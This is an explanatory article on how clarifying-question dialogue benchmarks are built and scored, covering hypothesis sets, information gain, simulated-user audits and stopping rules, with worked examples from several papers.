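# Finding a hidden answer by asking questions: the task, and why success rate needs dialogue length beside it

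## The task: one correct answer, an incomplete request, and questions

In an information-seeking dialogue, a system receives an incomplete request and has to ask for the missing information before it can answer correctly. *INFOGATHERER* (2026), a paper about question-asking in medicine and law, gives a small example that has all the parts of this task. A patient writes to a medical agent, "I have a sore throat and cough." Allergy, flu, or COVID could explain these symptoms. The agent asks whether the patient has noticed any loss of smell, the patient says yes, and COVID becomes the most likely of the three.

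The agent is the dialogue system that asks the questions and gives the final answer. The patient's opening message is an underspecified query because it leaves out facts the agent needs to tell one illness from another. The three illnesses form the hypothesis set, and the illness the patient really has is the true hypothesis. The hidden facts are those the patient knows but did not write down, such as the loss of smell, and the agent can get them only by asking. Tests of this kind seldom use real patients. Instead, a program called the simulated user, usually a language model, holds the query and the hidden facts and answers in the patient's place. In *INFOGATHERER*, only the scorer, not the agent or the simulated user, has access to the true hypothesis.

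Whether the agent sees the hypothesis set at the start makes a large difference. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*. On a set of medical dialogues covering five diseases, GPT-4 with ordinary prompting named the right disease in 91.3% of cases when it was given the list of diseases and in 44.2% when it had to generate the candidates itself.

"Underspecified" has a fairly strict sense in this literature. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes it from "ambiguous". An ambiguous request has several readings, each with its own answer, while an underspecified request can be perfectly clear but lacks a fact needed to answer it. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The question is clear, but it can't be answered without knowing how many eggs she started with. The distinction matters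 less for testing, because ambiguous questions can be used to build much the same test. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating each reading as a hypothesis and the reading the user had in mind as the true one.

During the dialogue, the agent keeps a belief state, which is the weight it currently gives each hypothesis. It asks a question, the simulated user answers, and the agent updates the weights. Each question and its answer make up one turn. After each turn, the agent either asks another question or commits to a final answer, typically once its confidence in the leading hypothesis reaches a stopping threshold. Most tests also set a question budget, which is the maximum number of turns.

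According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the agent should stop when every remaining possibility gives the same answer. In one of their examples, the hidden animal can swim and there are four candidates: a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking whether it has gills identifies the shark in one turn, but if the animal is the penguin, the same question leaves three candidates. The length of a single dialogue therefore depends partly on which candidate is correct, so one short or long dialogue may not reflect the agent's skill.

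### Bits, entropy and expected information gain

Some questions are more informative than others, and information theory measures the difference in bits. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit on average if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, less if one was more likely, and none if the agent already knew the answer.

Entropy measures how uncertain the belief state is, in bits. For hypotheses with weights p₁ to pₙ, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. When all n hypotheses are equally likely, this reduces to log₂ n, which gives 1 bit for two hypotheses and 3 bits for eight. Uneven weights lower the entropy, since the agent then favours some hypotheses over others. Hu and colleagues illustrate a belief state with three hypotheses weighted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its entropy is 1.49 bits, compared with 1.58 for three equally likely hypotheses.

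The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the question is answered, weighting each possible answer by how likely it is.

In the sore throat example, suppose the three illnesses start out equally likely and, as a simplification, that COVID always takes away the sense of smell and the other two never do. The entropy at the start is 1.58 bits. If we ask whether the patient has lost their sense of smell, there is a one in three chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a two in three chance of a no, which leaves flu and allergy equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.67 bits, so the question has an expected gain of about 0.92 bits. A question about coughing would gain nothing, because the patient has already mentioned the cough.

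Hu and colleagues' method eliminates hypotheses outright, but they concede that real symptoms don't always allow this, since a patient without a fever may still have COVID. Such evidence changes the probabilities of the hypotheses without eliminating any, so the question yields less information than a calculation that assumes elimination would suggest.

When each hypothesis determines the answer, the expected gain of a yes/no question depends only on how it splits the weights. An even split gains one bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. Any strategy that always finds the target with such questions therefore needs, on average, at least as many questions as there are bits of entropy at the start, a standard result stated in *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016). This minimum applies only to yes/no answers. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also allows "unknown" as an answer, which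 raises the maximum gain per question to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A patient who replies in whole sentences can convey more than that in a single turn.

### Eight candidates, two agents

Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates and two agents that never make a mistake. The first agent always asks about a feature that half of the remaining candidates share. This cuts the candidates from eight to four to two to one, so it always knows the answer after three questions. The second agent asks about the candidates one at a time. It needs at most seven questions, because after seven noes only the eighth candidate is left.

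| Position of the target in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, halving | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Turns, one by one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4.375 |

Both agents have a success rate of 100%, so we need dialogue length to tell them apart. The length has to be an average, because the agent that goes down the list is quicker when the target is first or second.

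Expected information gain accounts for the difference. The halving agent's first question gains 1 bit. The other agent's first question splits the set one against seven, which gains 3 bits with a chance of one in eight and 0.19 bits otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.54 bits. The gap in the number of questions grows quickly with the size of the set. *Discussion of Twenty Questions Problem* (You, 2009) calculates that finding a ball hidden in one of twenty boxes takes 10.45 questions on average when checking boxes one by one and 4.4 when halving. With 64 candidates, the averages are about 32.5 and 6.

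These figures leave out the final answer, which some papers count as a question. *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2023) counts it, and so gives 3.5 turns for halving eight candidates.

Some real agents have done worse than going down a list. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) had Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, play on sets of eight candidates. In one test set, it found the target in 56.7% of games and averaged 7.1 questions in the games it won. Reading out the list would have won every game in about 4.5 questions on average, counting the question that named the target. After training on pairs of more and less informative questions, the model won 68.9% of games and averaged 5.2 questions in those. The difference between asking questions and asking them well therefore matters in practice,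 though these results shouldn't be taken as a judgment of current agents.

Success rate is the share of dialogues that end with the true hypothesis. Mean dialogue length is the average number of turns over all dialogues, successful or not.

### From a parlour game to a benchmark

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it with yes/no questions. It was a familiar parlour game by the 1780s and became a radio and television quiz in the twentieth century. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty questions can identify one object among 2²⁰, or just over a million. The Polish television version reportedly ended after two mathematicians began asking where the word fell in alphabetical order, which let them find practically any word within the limit.

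Psychologists began using the game to study how people search. Bertolazzi and colleagues trace this work back to experiments with children that Mosher and Hornsby published in 1966. Younger children tend to name items one at a time ("Is it a dog?"), while older ones learn to ask about features that several items share. Later studies found that preschool children often keep asking questions when only one candidate is left, a mistake that is also common in dialogue agents.

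*GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016) is an early large collection of such games for dialogue systems. Online workers played in pairs over a photograph. One player was assigned an object in the picture, and the other tried to locate it by asking yes/no questions. The questioner could see the picture but got a list of objects only when it was time to guess. The dataset has 155,280 dialogues, with an average of 5.2 questions each. The questioner picked the right object in 84.6% of them, or 91% excluding games that ended early. Pictures with more objects took more questions. The number rose faster than it would if each question halved the remaining candidates, but slower than if questioners asked about the objects one by one. The paper suggests three reasons why people fell short of halving: they could not see how many objects were in play, some like to list things, and some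 asked an extra question to make sure. The rules already discouraged long dialogues with a small penalty for each question.

In 2023, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested a large language model, ChatGPT, as the questioner in guessing games with sets of eight and sixteen items. They found that its first question was almost as informative as the best possible one, but its later questions gained less information than naming items one by one would have. The next year, Hu and colleagues extended the task from guessing games to medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting. Their method simulates the possible answers to several questions before choosing one to ask, and they reported conversation length alongside success rate throughout.

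*INFOGATHERER* followed in March 2026 and defined the whole task in general terms. One hypothesis in a finite set is true, the agent updates its belief state after each answer, and the dialogue ends when the agent is confident enough. The paper's agent combines the user's answers with evidence from retrieved documents, on cases drawn from medical and bar exams. The paper measures mean dialogue length as well as success rate because an agent with no limit on its questions could succeed almost every time.

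*RE-SEARCH*, from November 2026, extends the game much further. A model sees the research problem of a published paper and can ask up to 100 questions to work out the paper's main idea. It has no list of possible answers to halve. A panel of language models grades its best guess from 1 to 10, so the game no longer ends in the right-or-wrong result that a success rate depends on.

### Clarification without a correct answer

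Much everyday clarification has no single correct answer. Before making an image, an assistant may ask what style the user likes or what time of day the scene should show. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tests assistants on questions of this kind. Because many pictures could satisfy the same user, the paper reports how much of the hidden detail each assistant recovers.

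*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that depend more on personal preference. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what should count as a valid email address. None of these questions has one correct answer for everybody. The model then predicted each person's choices on new examples, and its score measured how well the predictions matched that person's choices. An agent can do well or badly on such a test, but it cannot find a single correct answer the way it finds a diagnosis. There is also no single right question to ask, which makes objective scoring difficult. *QuestBench* gives this as its reason for avoiding preferences.

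A test can have one correct answer even when its subject is a matter of taste. Ta and colleagues include 377 shopping requests in their benchmark. For each request, they treat the candidate products as the hypothesis set and pick one at random as the product the user wants, so the agent's answer is either right or wrong. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real shopper might be happy with their second choice, but the test would still count it as a failure.

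## Building the test cases and the simulated user

### Writing a query that leaves something out

The underspecified query is the hardest part of a test case to get right. The agent can answer without asking anything if the query reveals too much, and asking won't help if the hidden facts don't determine the answer.

One recipe starts from exam questions, which already contain everything needed to answer them. *INFOGATHERER* uses 1,273 medical questions from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions, and 211 legal questions from BarExamQA, which follows the style of the American bar exam. The steps for a legal question are:

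1. Cut the description of the case down to a vague opening, which becomes the query.
2. Have a language model turn the original text, sentence by sentence, into atomic facts. Each fact must follow strictly from its sentence and make sense when read on its own.
3. Take the four answer choices as the hypothesis set and the correct choice as the true hypothesis.
4. Have a language model throw out cases that are wrong or incomplete.

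The medical cases follow the same pattern. This method takes little work because the exam writers have already supplied the right answer and some plausible wrong ones, but the paper's examples show how it can fail. In the medical one, doctors place a catheter in a 62-year-old man to measure the pressures in the right side of his heart, and the query asks for the normal values in the right ventricle. One hidden fact is that all his pressures are normal, but the agent doesn't need it because the query already asks for normal values and the answer, 25/5 mmHg, is textbook knowledge.

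The legal example has the opposite problem. A homeowner wants compensation for damage from a neighbour's trees and asks what orders a court may make. The true hypothesis is a section of a New South Wales statute, but neither of the two hidden facts printed with the case includes the properties' location. Unless the answer choices reveal the location, an agent could learn both facts and still not know which law applies.

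*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answer instead. An annotator picks a little-known target and a popular distractor that resembles it, then puts the attributes they share into the query and keeps those that only the target has as the hidden facts. In one case, the target is Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, and the distractor is baseball. The query describes a sport in which two sides alternate between attack and defence and players take turns hitting a projectile that often exceeds 100 mph. The hidden facts are that the projectile is a plastic puck, that players hit it with a long wooden rod, that defenders block it with wooden boards, and that the field is fan-shaped and about 300 metres long.

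Other annotators then check that the target has every attribute listed and that the query and hidden facts together leave only one answer. At least two of them reword each query and check that the same candidates still fit, so that the difficulty comes from a missing fact rather than the phrasing. To make sure the agent has to ask, annotators look through the first five pages of Google results by hand, and three language models try to answer without asking. If two of the three succeed, the query goes back for revision. The final set has 210 questions, 139 in English and 71 in Chinese.

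This work is slow, and it makes the obvious guess right far less often in the test cases than in everyday use, where somebody who describes a team sport with a very fast ball usually means baseball. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests what agents remember about their users, automates part of the checking. A critic model is given only the opening statement and rejects or rewrites any task whose answer it can recover.

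### The floor and the ceiling

Once the cases have been built and checked, each agent should also run through them twice without a dialogue. In one run it answers from the query alone, which gives the no-question floor. In the other it gets all the hidden facts at the start, which gives the full-information ceiling.

The best score in InteractComp was 71.50% (o3) when the model had all the hidden facts and 13.73% (GPT-5) when it had to ask for them. OpenAI released both models in 2025. Comparing the two conditions only makes sense for one model at a time, so the table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models that Deng and colleagues tested.

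| Model | Query only | Search, no questions | Questions, no search | Search and questions | All hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.62 | 9.52 | 25.24 | 13.73 | 67.88 |
| o3 | 5.18 | 8.81 | 12.86 | 10.00 | 71.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.11 | 8.29 | 15.24 | 11.74 | 65.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.85 | 7.25 | 15.71 | 7.46 | 59.07 |
| GPT-4o | 2.38 | 7.77 | 7.62 | 7.62 | 40.93 |

The floor is the success rate an agent can reach without asking questions. It can succeed this way through a lucky guess, a query that reveals too much, or an exam question the model remembers from training. GPT-5 scored 7.62% from the query alone and 9.52% when it could also search the web. Since it could also search in the main test, 9.52% is the fairer floor, and asking questions raised its score only about four points above that.

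At the ceiling, where it had all the facts, GPT-5 still got about a third of the cases wrong, and better questions would probably not have rescued those. It got about two thirds right, so the task was not simply too hard for it. Asking could have raised its score by 58 points, from floor to ceiling, and GPT-5 gained about 7% of that. Most of its failures came from facts it never obtained, which fits with the finding that it did better when the rules forced it to ask more. Four of the five models also did better when they could not search, perhaps because a model stops asking once a search turns up a plausible answer. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

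Both baselines have flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the three models that screened the queries, so their floors are low partly because of that selection. The ceiling may also be too low, because models that had the hidden facts answered in a single step, whereas in the dialogues they had ten steps and could look things up. For a fair ceiling, the agent would need the same tools it has in the dialogues.

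Sometimes the baseline success rate is that of random guessing. *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) has agents identify one dress in a gallery of similar photographs, with no description to start from. A random guess is right 4.2% of the time in the largest galleries, which average 25.7 dresses, and 14.5% of the time in the smallest, which average 7.1, so success rates in the two settings aren't directly comparable.

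*INFOGATHERER* reports neither a floor nor a ceiling, which makes its results harder to interpret. The simplest agent in the paper, which only decides at each turn whether to ask or answer, scored 17.1% on the legal cases with GPT-5 nano, while picking one of the four choices at random would give 25%. With 211 cases, the gap is unlikely to be bad luck. The vague openings may steer the model towards particular wrong answers, or some of the cases may be faulty. A floor and a ceiling would help distinguish between these explanations.

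### What the agent sees and what the user may say

The next choice is whether to show the agent the hypothesis set. *INFOGATHERER* shows every agent the answer choices. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets in Twenty Questions, and tells the agent only which of the three categories the target belongs to.

Showing the agent the set of possible answers isolates the skill of choosing questions, and it makes scoring trivial and the success rate of random guessing easy to calculate. Hiding the set is closer to most real requests, because the agent has to think of the possibilities itself. But then somebody has to decide whether a free answer matches the target. Choudhury and colleagues require an exact match apart from capital letters, and added some alternative names by hand, such as "dassie" for the rock hyrax. Their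 list has no alternative for "Sumatran orangutan", so an agent that answers "orangutan" fails.

The effect of hiding the set of possible answers from the agent depends heavily on the set's size. When GPT-4 used the question-planning method of Hu and colleagues, hiding a list of five diseases roughly halved its success rate, but hiding a collection of 1,854 objects lowered the rate only from 37.5% to 28.0%. This makes sense, since a list of five rules out nearly everything the agent might otherwise have considered. Results with the set shown should not be ranked together with results with it hidden.

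The test also has to limit what the simulated user may say. In InteractComp, the user can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Deng and colleagues chose this so that the agent must commit to a specific idea and test it. If the user could reply freely, an agent might ask for a full description and get most of the hidden facts at once.

The simulated user can answer "I don't know" because the list of hidden facts is never complete. Under its instructions, it must treat the list as the entire truth, say yes only if the list clearly supports the claim and no only if the list contradicts it, and use no outside knowledge. This prevents the user from making things up, but it can leave good questions unanswered. "Is the sport Swiss?" would nearly identify Hornussen, yet the reply would be "I don't know" because the hidden facts don't mention Switzerland. Deng and colleagues blame 5.6% to 8.8%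 of failures on ineffective questions, including ones about attributes missing from the list, so some of these failures are due to the list rather than the agent.

Free-text replies are more natural and carry more information per turn. When Deng and colleagues allowed them, GPT-5's score rose from 13.73% to 25.71%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 7.46% to 7.62%. Free-text replies need limits too. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test of medical agents, the simulated patient may paraphrase the case record but may not add symptoms, medications or test results.

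A limit on how much each reply reveals is harder to enforce. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* instructs its simulated user to give one detail at a time and to deflect open-ended questions. In an audit, however, 31% of 667 replies to one assistant contained two or more hidden details, as did 20% of replies to a second assistant. Nearly all of these details were on topics the assistant had asked about, but each extra detail may still save it a question. Dialogue lengths are therefore hard to compare between a test with free-form replies and one that allows only yes or no.

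For questions that break the rules, AMIGO adds the reply "Skip", which uses up a turn and reveals nothing. An agent may not ask about the colour or sleeve length of the dress, for example, or go through the photographs by number. These bans push agents towards subtler details such as seams and necklines, and the number of skips measures how well they follow instructions.

### Rules for guessing

The rules must also cover what happens when the agent names the wrong answer. In InteractComp and AMIGO, the agent gets one final answer, which ends the dialogue. In *BED-LLM*, the agent guesses by asking a question like any other, such as "Is it a zebra?" A wrong guess uses up one of the twenty questions, and play continues.

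Letting play continue after a wrong answer encourages guessing. Suppose that the remaining candidates are equally likely and that naming an answer counts as a turn. With two candidates left, guessing straight away finds the answer in 1.5 turns on average, while asking a question to separate them first always takes 2. With three left, guessing is still faster, at 2 turns on average against 2.33. With four, both approaches take the same number of turns on average, and with five or more it is faster to split the candidates first. An efficient agent would therefore start guessing once three candidates remain, and its success rate would not suffer as long as it had turns left. If the agent were allowed only one final answer, the same guess would fail two times out of three.

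Repeated guesses can make a success rate meaningless when the hypothesis set is small. Hu and colleagues let the dialogue run until the agent names the right answer or runs out of turns, and their dataset with five diseases allows five turns. An agent could therefore succeed every time by naming the diseases one by one, taking three turns on average if the diseases were equally common. GPT-4 with ordinary prompting did worse on both measures, with a 91.3% success rate and an average of 3.3 turns. With the planning method, it reached 97.0% in 2.1 turns, which is better than listing the diseases only in dialogue length.

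Another reason to avoid repeated guesses in diagnosis is that the simulated user has to know the true hypothesis to reject a wrong one. Real patients don't know their diagnosis, so they can't tell a doctor that a guess is wrong. Allowing only one final answer is more realistic, and the simulated user then doesn't need to know the diagnosis.

Choudhury and colleagues track progress without giving the agent feedback. After every turn, they score the agent's current best guess, but they leave the guess out of the dialogue and don't tell the agent whether it was right. This gives a success rate for every question budget from a single set of games.

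The rules must also cover an agent that runs out of turns. InteractComp requires an answer at the last step, and AMIGO counts a missing answer as a failure. The agent in *INFOGATHERER* abstains if it has not reached its stopping threshold of 0.85 after 15 turns. Abstaining may be wise in medicine, but it lowers the success rate in a test that counts only right answers, because even a random guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time. The same rule should apply to all agents in a comparison.

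### Auditing the simulated user

A wrong reply from the simulated user can easily look like a mistake by the agent. Wang and Mahjoubfar tried to make replies more reliable by putting each question to the simulated user in three different wordings and taking the majority answer. To check the resulting answers, they had a fashion expert look at the photographs and answer 500 questions from the dialogues. The expert agreed with the simulated user on 95.2% of them. They also put 3,327 questions to a simulated user running on a second model, which gave the same answer 90.8% of the time. The expert's answers are better evidence of accuracy, because both models belong to the Qwen family and may share some mistakes.

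Even with 95.2% agreement, errors can accumulate because a dialogue contains several replies. If every disagreement is an error by the simulated user and errors are independent, the chance of three correct replies in a row is 0.952³, or 86%. The halving agent, which needs three questions for eight candidates, would then miss about one target in seven. Over ten questions, the chance of at least one wrong reply is 39%. The full-information ceiling doesn't include these errors, since the agent gets the facts directly, so even perfect questioning may fall short of it.

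Other audits give similar or somewhat weaker results. Hu and colleagues checked a tenth of their interactions and found that 92.9% to 94.4% of the replies were accurate, depending on the task. Deng and colleagues had two people answer 100 questions from their dialogues. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 for one annotator and 0.69 for the other, compared with 0.90 for the fashion expert in AMIGO.

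The program that enforces the rules also needs checking. In AMIGO, it disagreed with human annotators on 60 of 1,000 questions. In 51 of those cases it had allowed a forbidden question, so some agents got information they should not have had.

A simulated user can also spoil the test with an accurate reply, by giving information too early. *UserProxyBench* (2026) examines simulated users in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, and gives the example of one stating a phone number before the agent has asked for it. The agent can still complete the task, but it no longer has to gather the information. The paper found that the most common fault of simulated users barely shows in the agent's score. A leak like the phone number should shorten the dialogue, which would look like efficient questioning.

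The simplest protection is to give the simulated user less information. In *VeriSim* (2026), the simulated patient has the medical record without the diagnosis. A separate verifier, which has the diagnosis, checks every reply for leaks and for agreement with the record before it reaches the agent. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) limits its simulated user's information for the same reason.

Withholding the answer from the simulated user may not be enough, because the language model playing that user knows much more about diseases and products than an ordinary person does. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) uses the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where a simulated reply is influenced by facts that the person being simulated could not know. The paper studies ratings, not dialogues, but warns that leakage could also make simulated users too helpful and inflate an agent's score.

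Simulated users can also contradict the case or themselves. *ARGUS* (2026) provides a checklist for catching users who invent facts, mix up the details of two items, withhold something they know when the agent asks for it, or say yes to a leading question that contains a wrong detail. The last error is especially harmful in a guessing task because it can confirm a false hypothesis. The simulated user in *BED-LLM* sees each question without the earlier dialogue, so a long exchange can't mislead it, but it also can't check a new reply against its old ones. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) audits whole conversations for contradictions and leaks. It reports the results separately, next to the assistant's scores, so readers can judge how far to trust those scores.

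It is harder to say whether simulated users behave like people. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged the patient's replies consistent with the records and clinically plausible. But simulated patients can be unrealistic as a group even when each reply is plausible. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score on a questionnaire. Across 17 models, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real respondents, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. This would weaken a test of questioning, because asking about a symptom that every patient reports gains no information. Larger models and better prompts reduced the problem but did not remove it. The problem is probably less serious when the simulated user has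 a fixed list of facts than when it has to make up its symptoms from a short description.

Real patients are also vaguer than simulated ones. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) changed an existing patient simulator so that it gave fewer specifics about where a symptom was, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse. Clinicians found the vaguer patients more realistic. An agent that needs one question to learn about a symptom from a cooperative simulated patient may need several with a real one, so tests with cooperative simulated patients are likely to underestimate dialogue length.

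*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench shopping tasks. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least like speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model behind the simulated user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than the gap between many of the agents that such tests compare.

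Rerunning part of the test with a different simulated user is an easy way to check whether a ranking depends on which one is used. Deng and colleagues did this on 50 questions by letting each model, instead of GPT-4o, answer its own questions. GPT-5 rose from 14% to 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 10% to 6%. These changes, of three questions and two, are too small to show which simulated user is better, but large enough to change the order of agents that are only a few points apart.

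## How the agent picks questions and decides to stop

After every answer, the agent decides whether to ask another question and, if so, which one. Both decisions depend on its belief state. An agent that reads too much into one answer will choose its next question based on the wrong candidates and stop too early.

The stopping rule can make dialogues several times longer. *INFOGATHERER* compares two simple agents built on the same language models. One averaged about two turns per dialogue and the other about ten, and they differed mainly in how they decided they had enough information to stop.

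### Letting the model decide

The agent with the short dialogues is only a prompted language model. It doesn't calculate weights for the hypotheses, so it stops when it decides it has enough information.

To make that judgement cautious, the prompt instructs the model to answer only if the dialogue explicitly contains all the information required, and to guess only when there is nothing left to ask. GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 32B, both released in 2025, still answered after 1.8 to 2.6 turns on average.

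MediQ, a medical questioning method from 2024, is the agent with the long dialogues. Before each turn, the model rates its own confidence three times, and it may answer only if the result reaches 0.95. This makes the agent wait longer before answering, but the rating is still self-reported. *INFOGATHERER* warns that such ratings can rise because the model keeps generating reasons for the same answer, even when the user has provided no useful information.

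A prompt can also influence dialogue length more directly. Hu and colleagues remind the agent of the possible answers from question 14 in 20-turn tasks and from question 3 in five-turn medical tasks. They tested five models using ordinary prompting and the list of answers. Successful dialogues averaged 12.6 to 17.0 turns in the 20-turn tasks and 3.0 to 3.5 in the test with five diseases. These averages are close to where the reminder appears, so they may reflect the prompt as much as the models.

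### Eliminating candidates

Uncertainty of Thoughts, the planning method of Hu and colleagues, keeps a list of candidates and crosses out those that an answer contradicts. It chooses each question as follows:

1. A language model proposes three questions that should split the remaining candidates about evenly.
2. For each question, the model sorts the candidates into those that would produce a yes and those that would produce a no.
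3. For each of the two possible answers, it proposes three follow-up questions and sorts the candidates again, until it has simulated three questions in a row.
4. The method scores every simulated question by how evenly it splits the candidates, then adds up the scores along each path.
5. The agent asks the opening question with the best expected total and crosses out the candidates that the real answer contradicts.

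The scores in step 4 come from the formula for the information gain of a yes/no split. If p is the total weight of the candidates on the yes side, then

gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is the entropy of the answer. The formula is short because it assumes that each candidate determines the answer, so the agent is unsure of the answer only because it doesn't know which candidate is correct. We can check the formula with eight equally likely candidates, two of which would produce a yes. The entropy starts at 3 bits. A yes leaves 1 bit and a no leaves 2.58, so the average afterwards is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.58 = 2.19 bits. The gain is 0.81 bits, and the formula gives the same figure for p = 0.25.

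Hu and colleagues found that this score didn't separate good questions from mediocre ones sharply enough, so they divide it by a number that grows as the split becomes less even. An even split keeps its full score of 1. A question that singles out one candidate in eight has a gain of 0.54 bits but an adjusted score of only 0.19. The adjustment discourages early guesses, which usually keeps dialogues short.

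Simulating further ahead also helped. With GPT-4, going from one simulated question to three raised the average success rate from 82.6% to 92.5% in medical diagnosis and from 63.5% to 67.3% in technical troubleshooting. It also took more computation. A version that dropped half of the candidate questions at each step used about half as many tokens, but its success rate was 3 to 6 percentage points lower.

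If the agent doesn't have the hypothesis set, the model has to generate its own list of five or ten candidates and update it as answers come in. In this case, the first three questions in the guessing game come from ordinary prompting, because a list made before the agent knows anything could mislead it.

The tests run by Hu and colleagues end only with a right answer or the last turn, but elimination also has a natural stopping rule, which is to answer when one candidate remains. Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *CA-BED* when they rerun the method with a stopping threshold of 1.0. The exact threshold hardly matters for an agent that eliminates, because with equally likely candidates its confidence jumps from 50% with two left to 100% with one left, so every threshold above 50% makes it stop at the same point.

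The agent's confidence is justified only if every answer rules out the candidates the agent eliminates. Real symptoms often don't rule candidates out, so Hu and colleagues suggest updating the candidates' probabilities instead.

### Four illnesses and a fever

An agent that updates probabilities applies Bayes' rule after each answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.

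Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses, and the chance of a fever is 0.9 with A, 0.8 with B, 0.2 with C and 0.1 with D. The agent asks about fever and the patient says yes. The new weights are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.60, so the answer provided about 0.40 bits of information. A no would have provided the same amount, with the weights in reverse order.

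An elimination agent has to assign each illness a single answer, yes for A and B and no for C and D. This looks like an even split, so the agent counts the patient's yes as a full bit of information and drops C and D, although there is still a 15% chance that the patient has one of them.

Now suppose the agent asks about headaches. Patients with A or C have a headache with probability 0.9, and patients with B or D have one with probability 0.1. Assume that within each illness, having a fever doesn't change these probabilities. The patient says yes again.

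| Illness | Chance of fever | Chance of headache | After the first yes, updating | After the first yes, eliminating | After both, updating | After both, eliminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The elimination agent has one candidate left, so it stops and answers A. It stops after these two questions whatever the answers are, and over many patients it would be right 76.5% of the time. An agent that updates probabilities would be right as often if it had to answer at this point, because the illness left after elimination is also the most probable one for every pair of answers. But its confidence would be 75% or 78%, depending on the answers, so with a stopping threshold of 80% it would always ask at least one more question.

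That extra question can correct a mistake. Suppose the agent asks about a rash, which has a chance of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in each of the other three. If the answer is yes, A rises to 96% and the agent stops. If the answer is no, A falls to 25% and C becomes the most likely at 50%, so the agent keeps asking. The elimination agent could never reach C, because it dropped C after the first answer.

### Two agents that use probabilities

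When an answer is only more or less likely under each hypothesis, the formula for expected information gain needs a second term:

expected gain = H(answer) − Σ pᵢ H(answer if hypothesis i is true).

The first term is how uncertain the agent is about the answer to the question. The second is how uncertain it would be, on average, if it already knew the true hypothesis. For the fever question, the first term is 1 bit, since yes and no are equally likely. The second is 0.60 bits, the average entropy of the answer when the chance of a yes is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1. The difference is 0.40 bits, as before.

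Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the formula with made-up numbers for a game in which the agent already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
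| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A formula with only the first term would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. When Choudhury and colleagues left out the second term, GPT-4o's success rate on celebrities fell from 86% to 64%.

The BED-LLM agent starts each turn by prompting a language model for a varied list of about fifteen candidates that fit the answers so far. It then drops any candidate for which the probability of any earlier answer is below 0.2, and gives the remaining candidates equal weight. The model generates about fifteen questions, and the agent asks the one with the largest expected gain.

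The check matters because language models fail to account for earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an earlier answer had established that the target was male. Without the check and the other steps that keep the list varied, GPT-4o found 25% of the animals, compared with 93% for the full method. Calculating how informative each question is also helps. When GPT-4o instead chose from the same kind of candidate questions using its own estimate of which was most informative, it found 70%.

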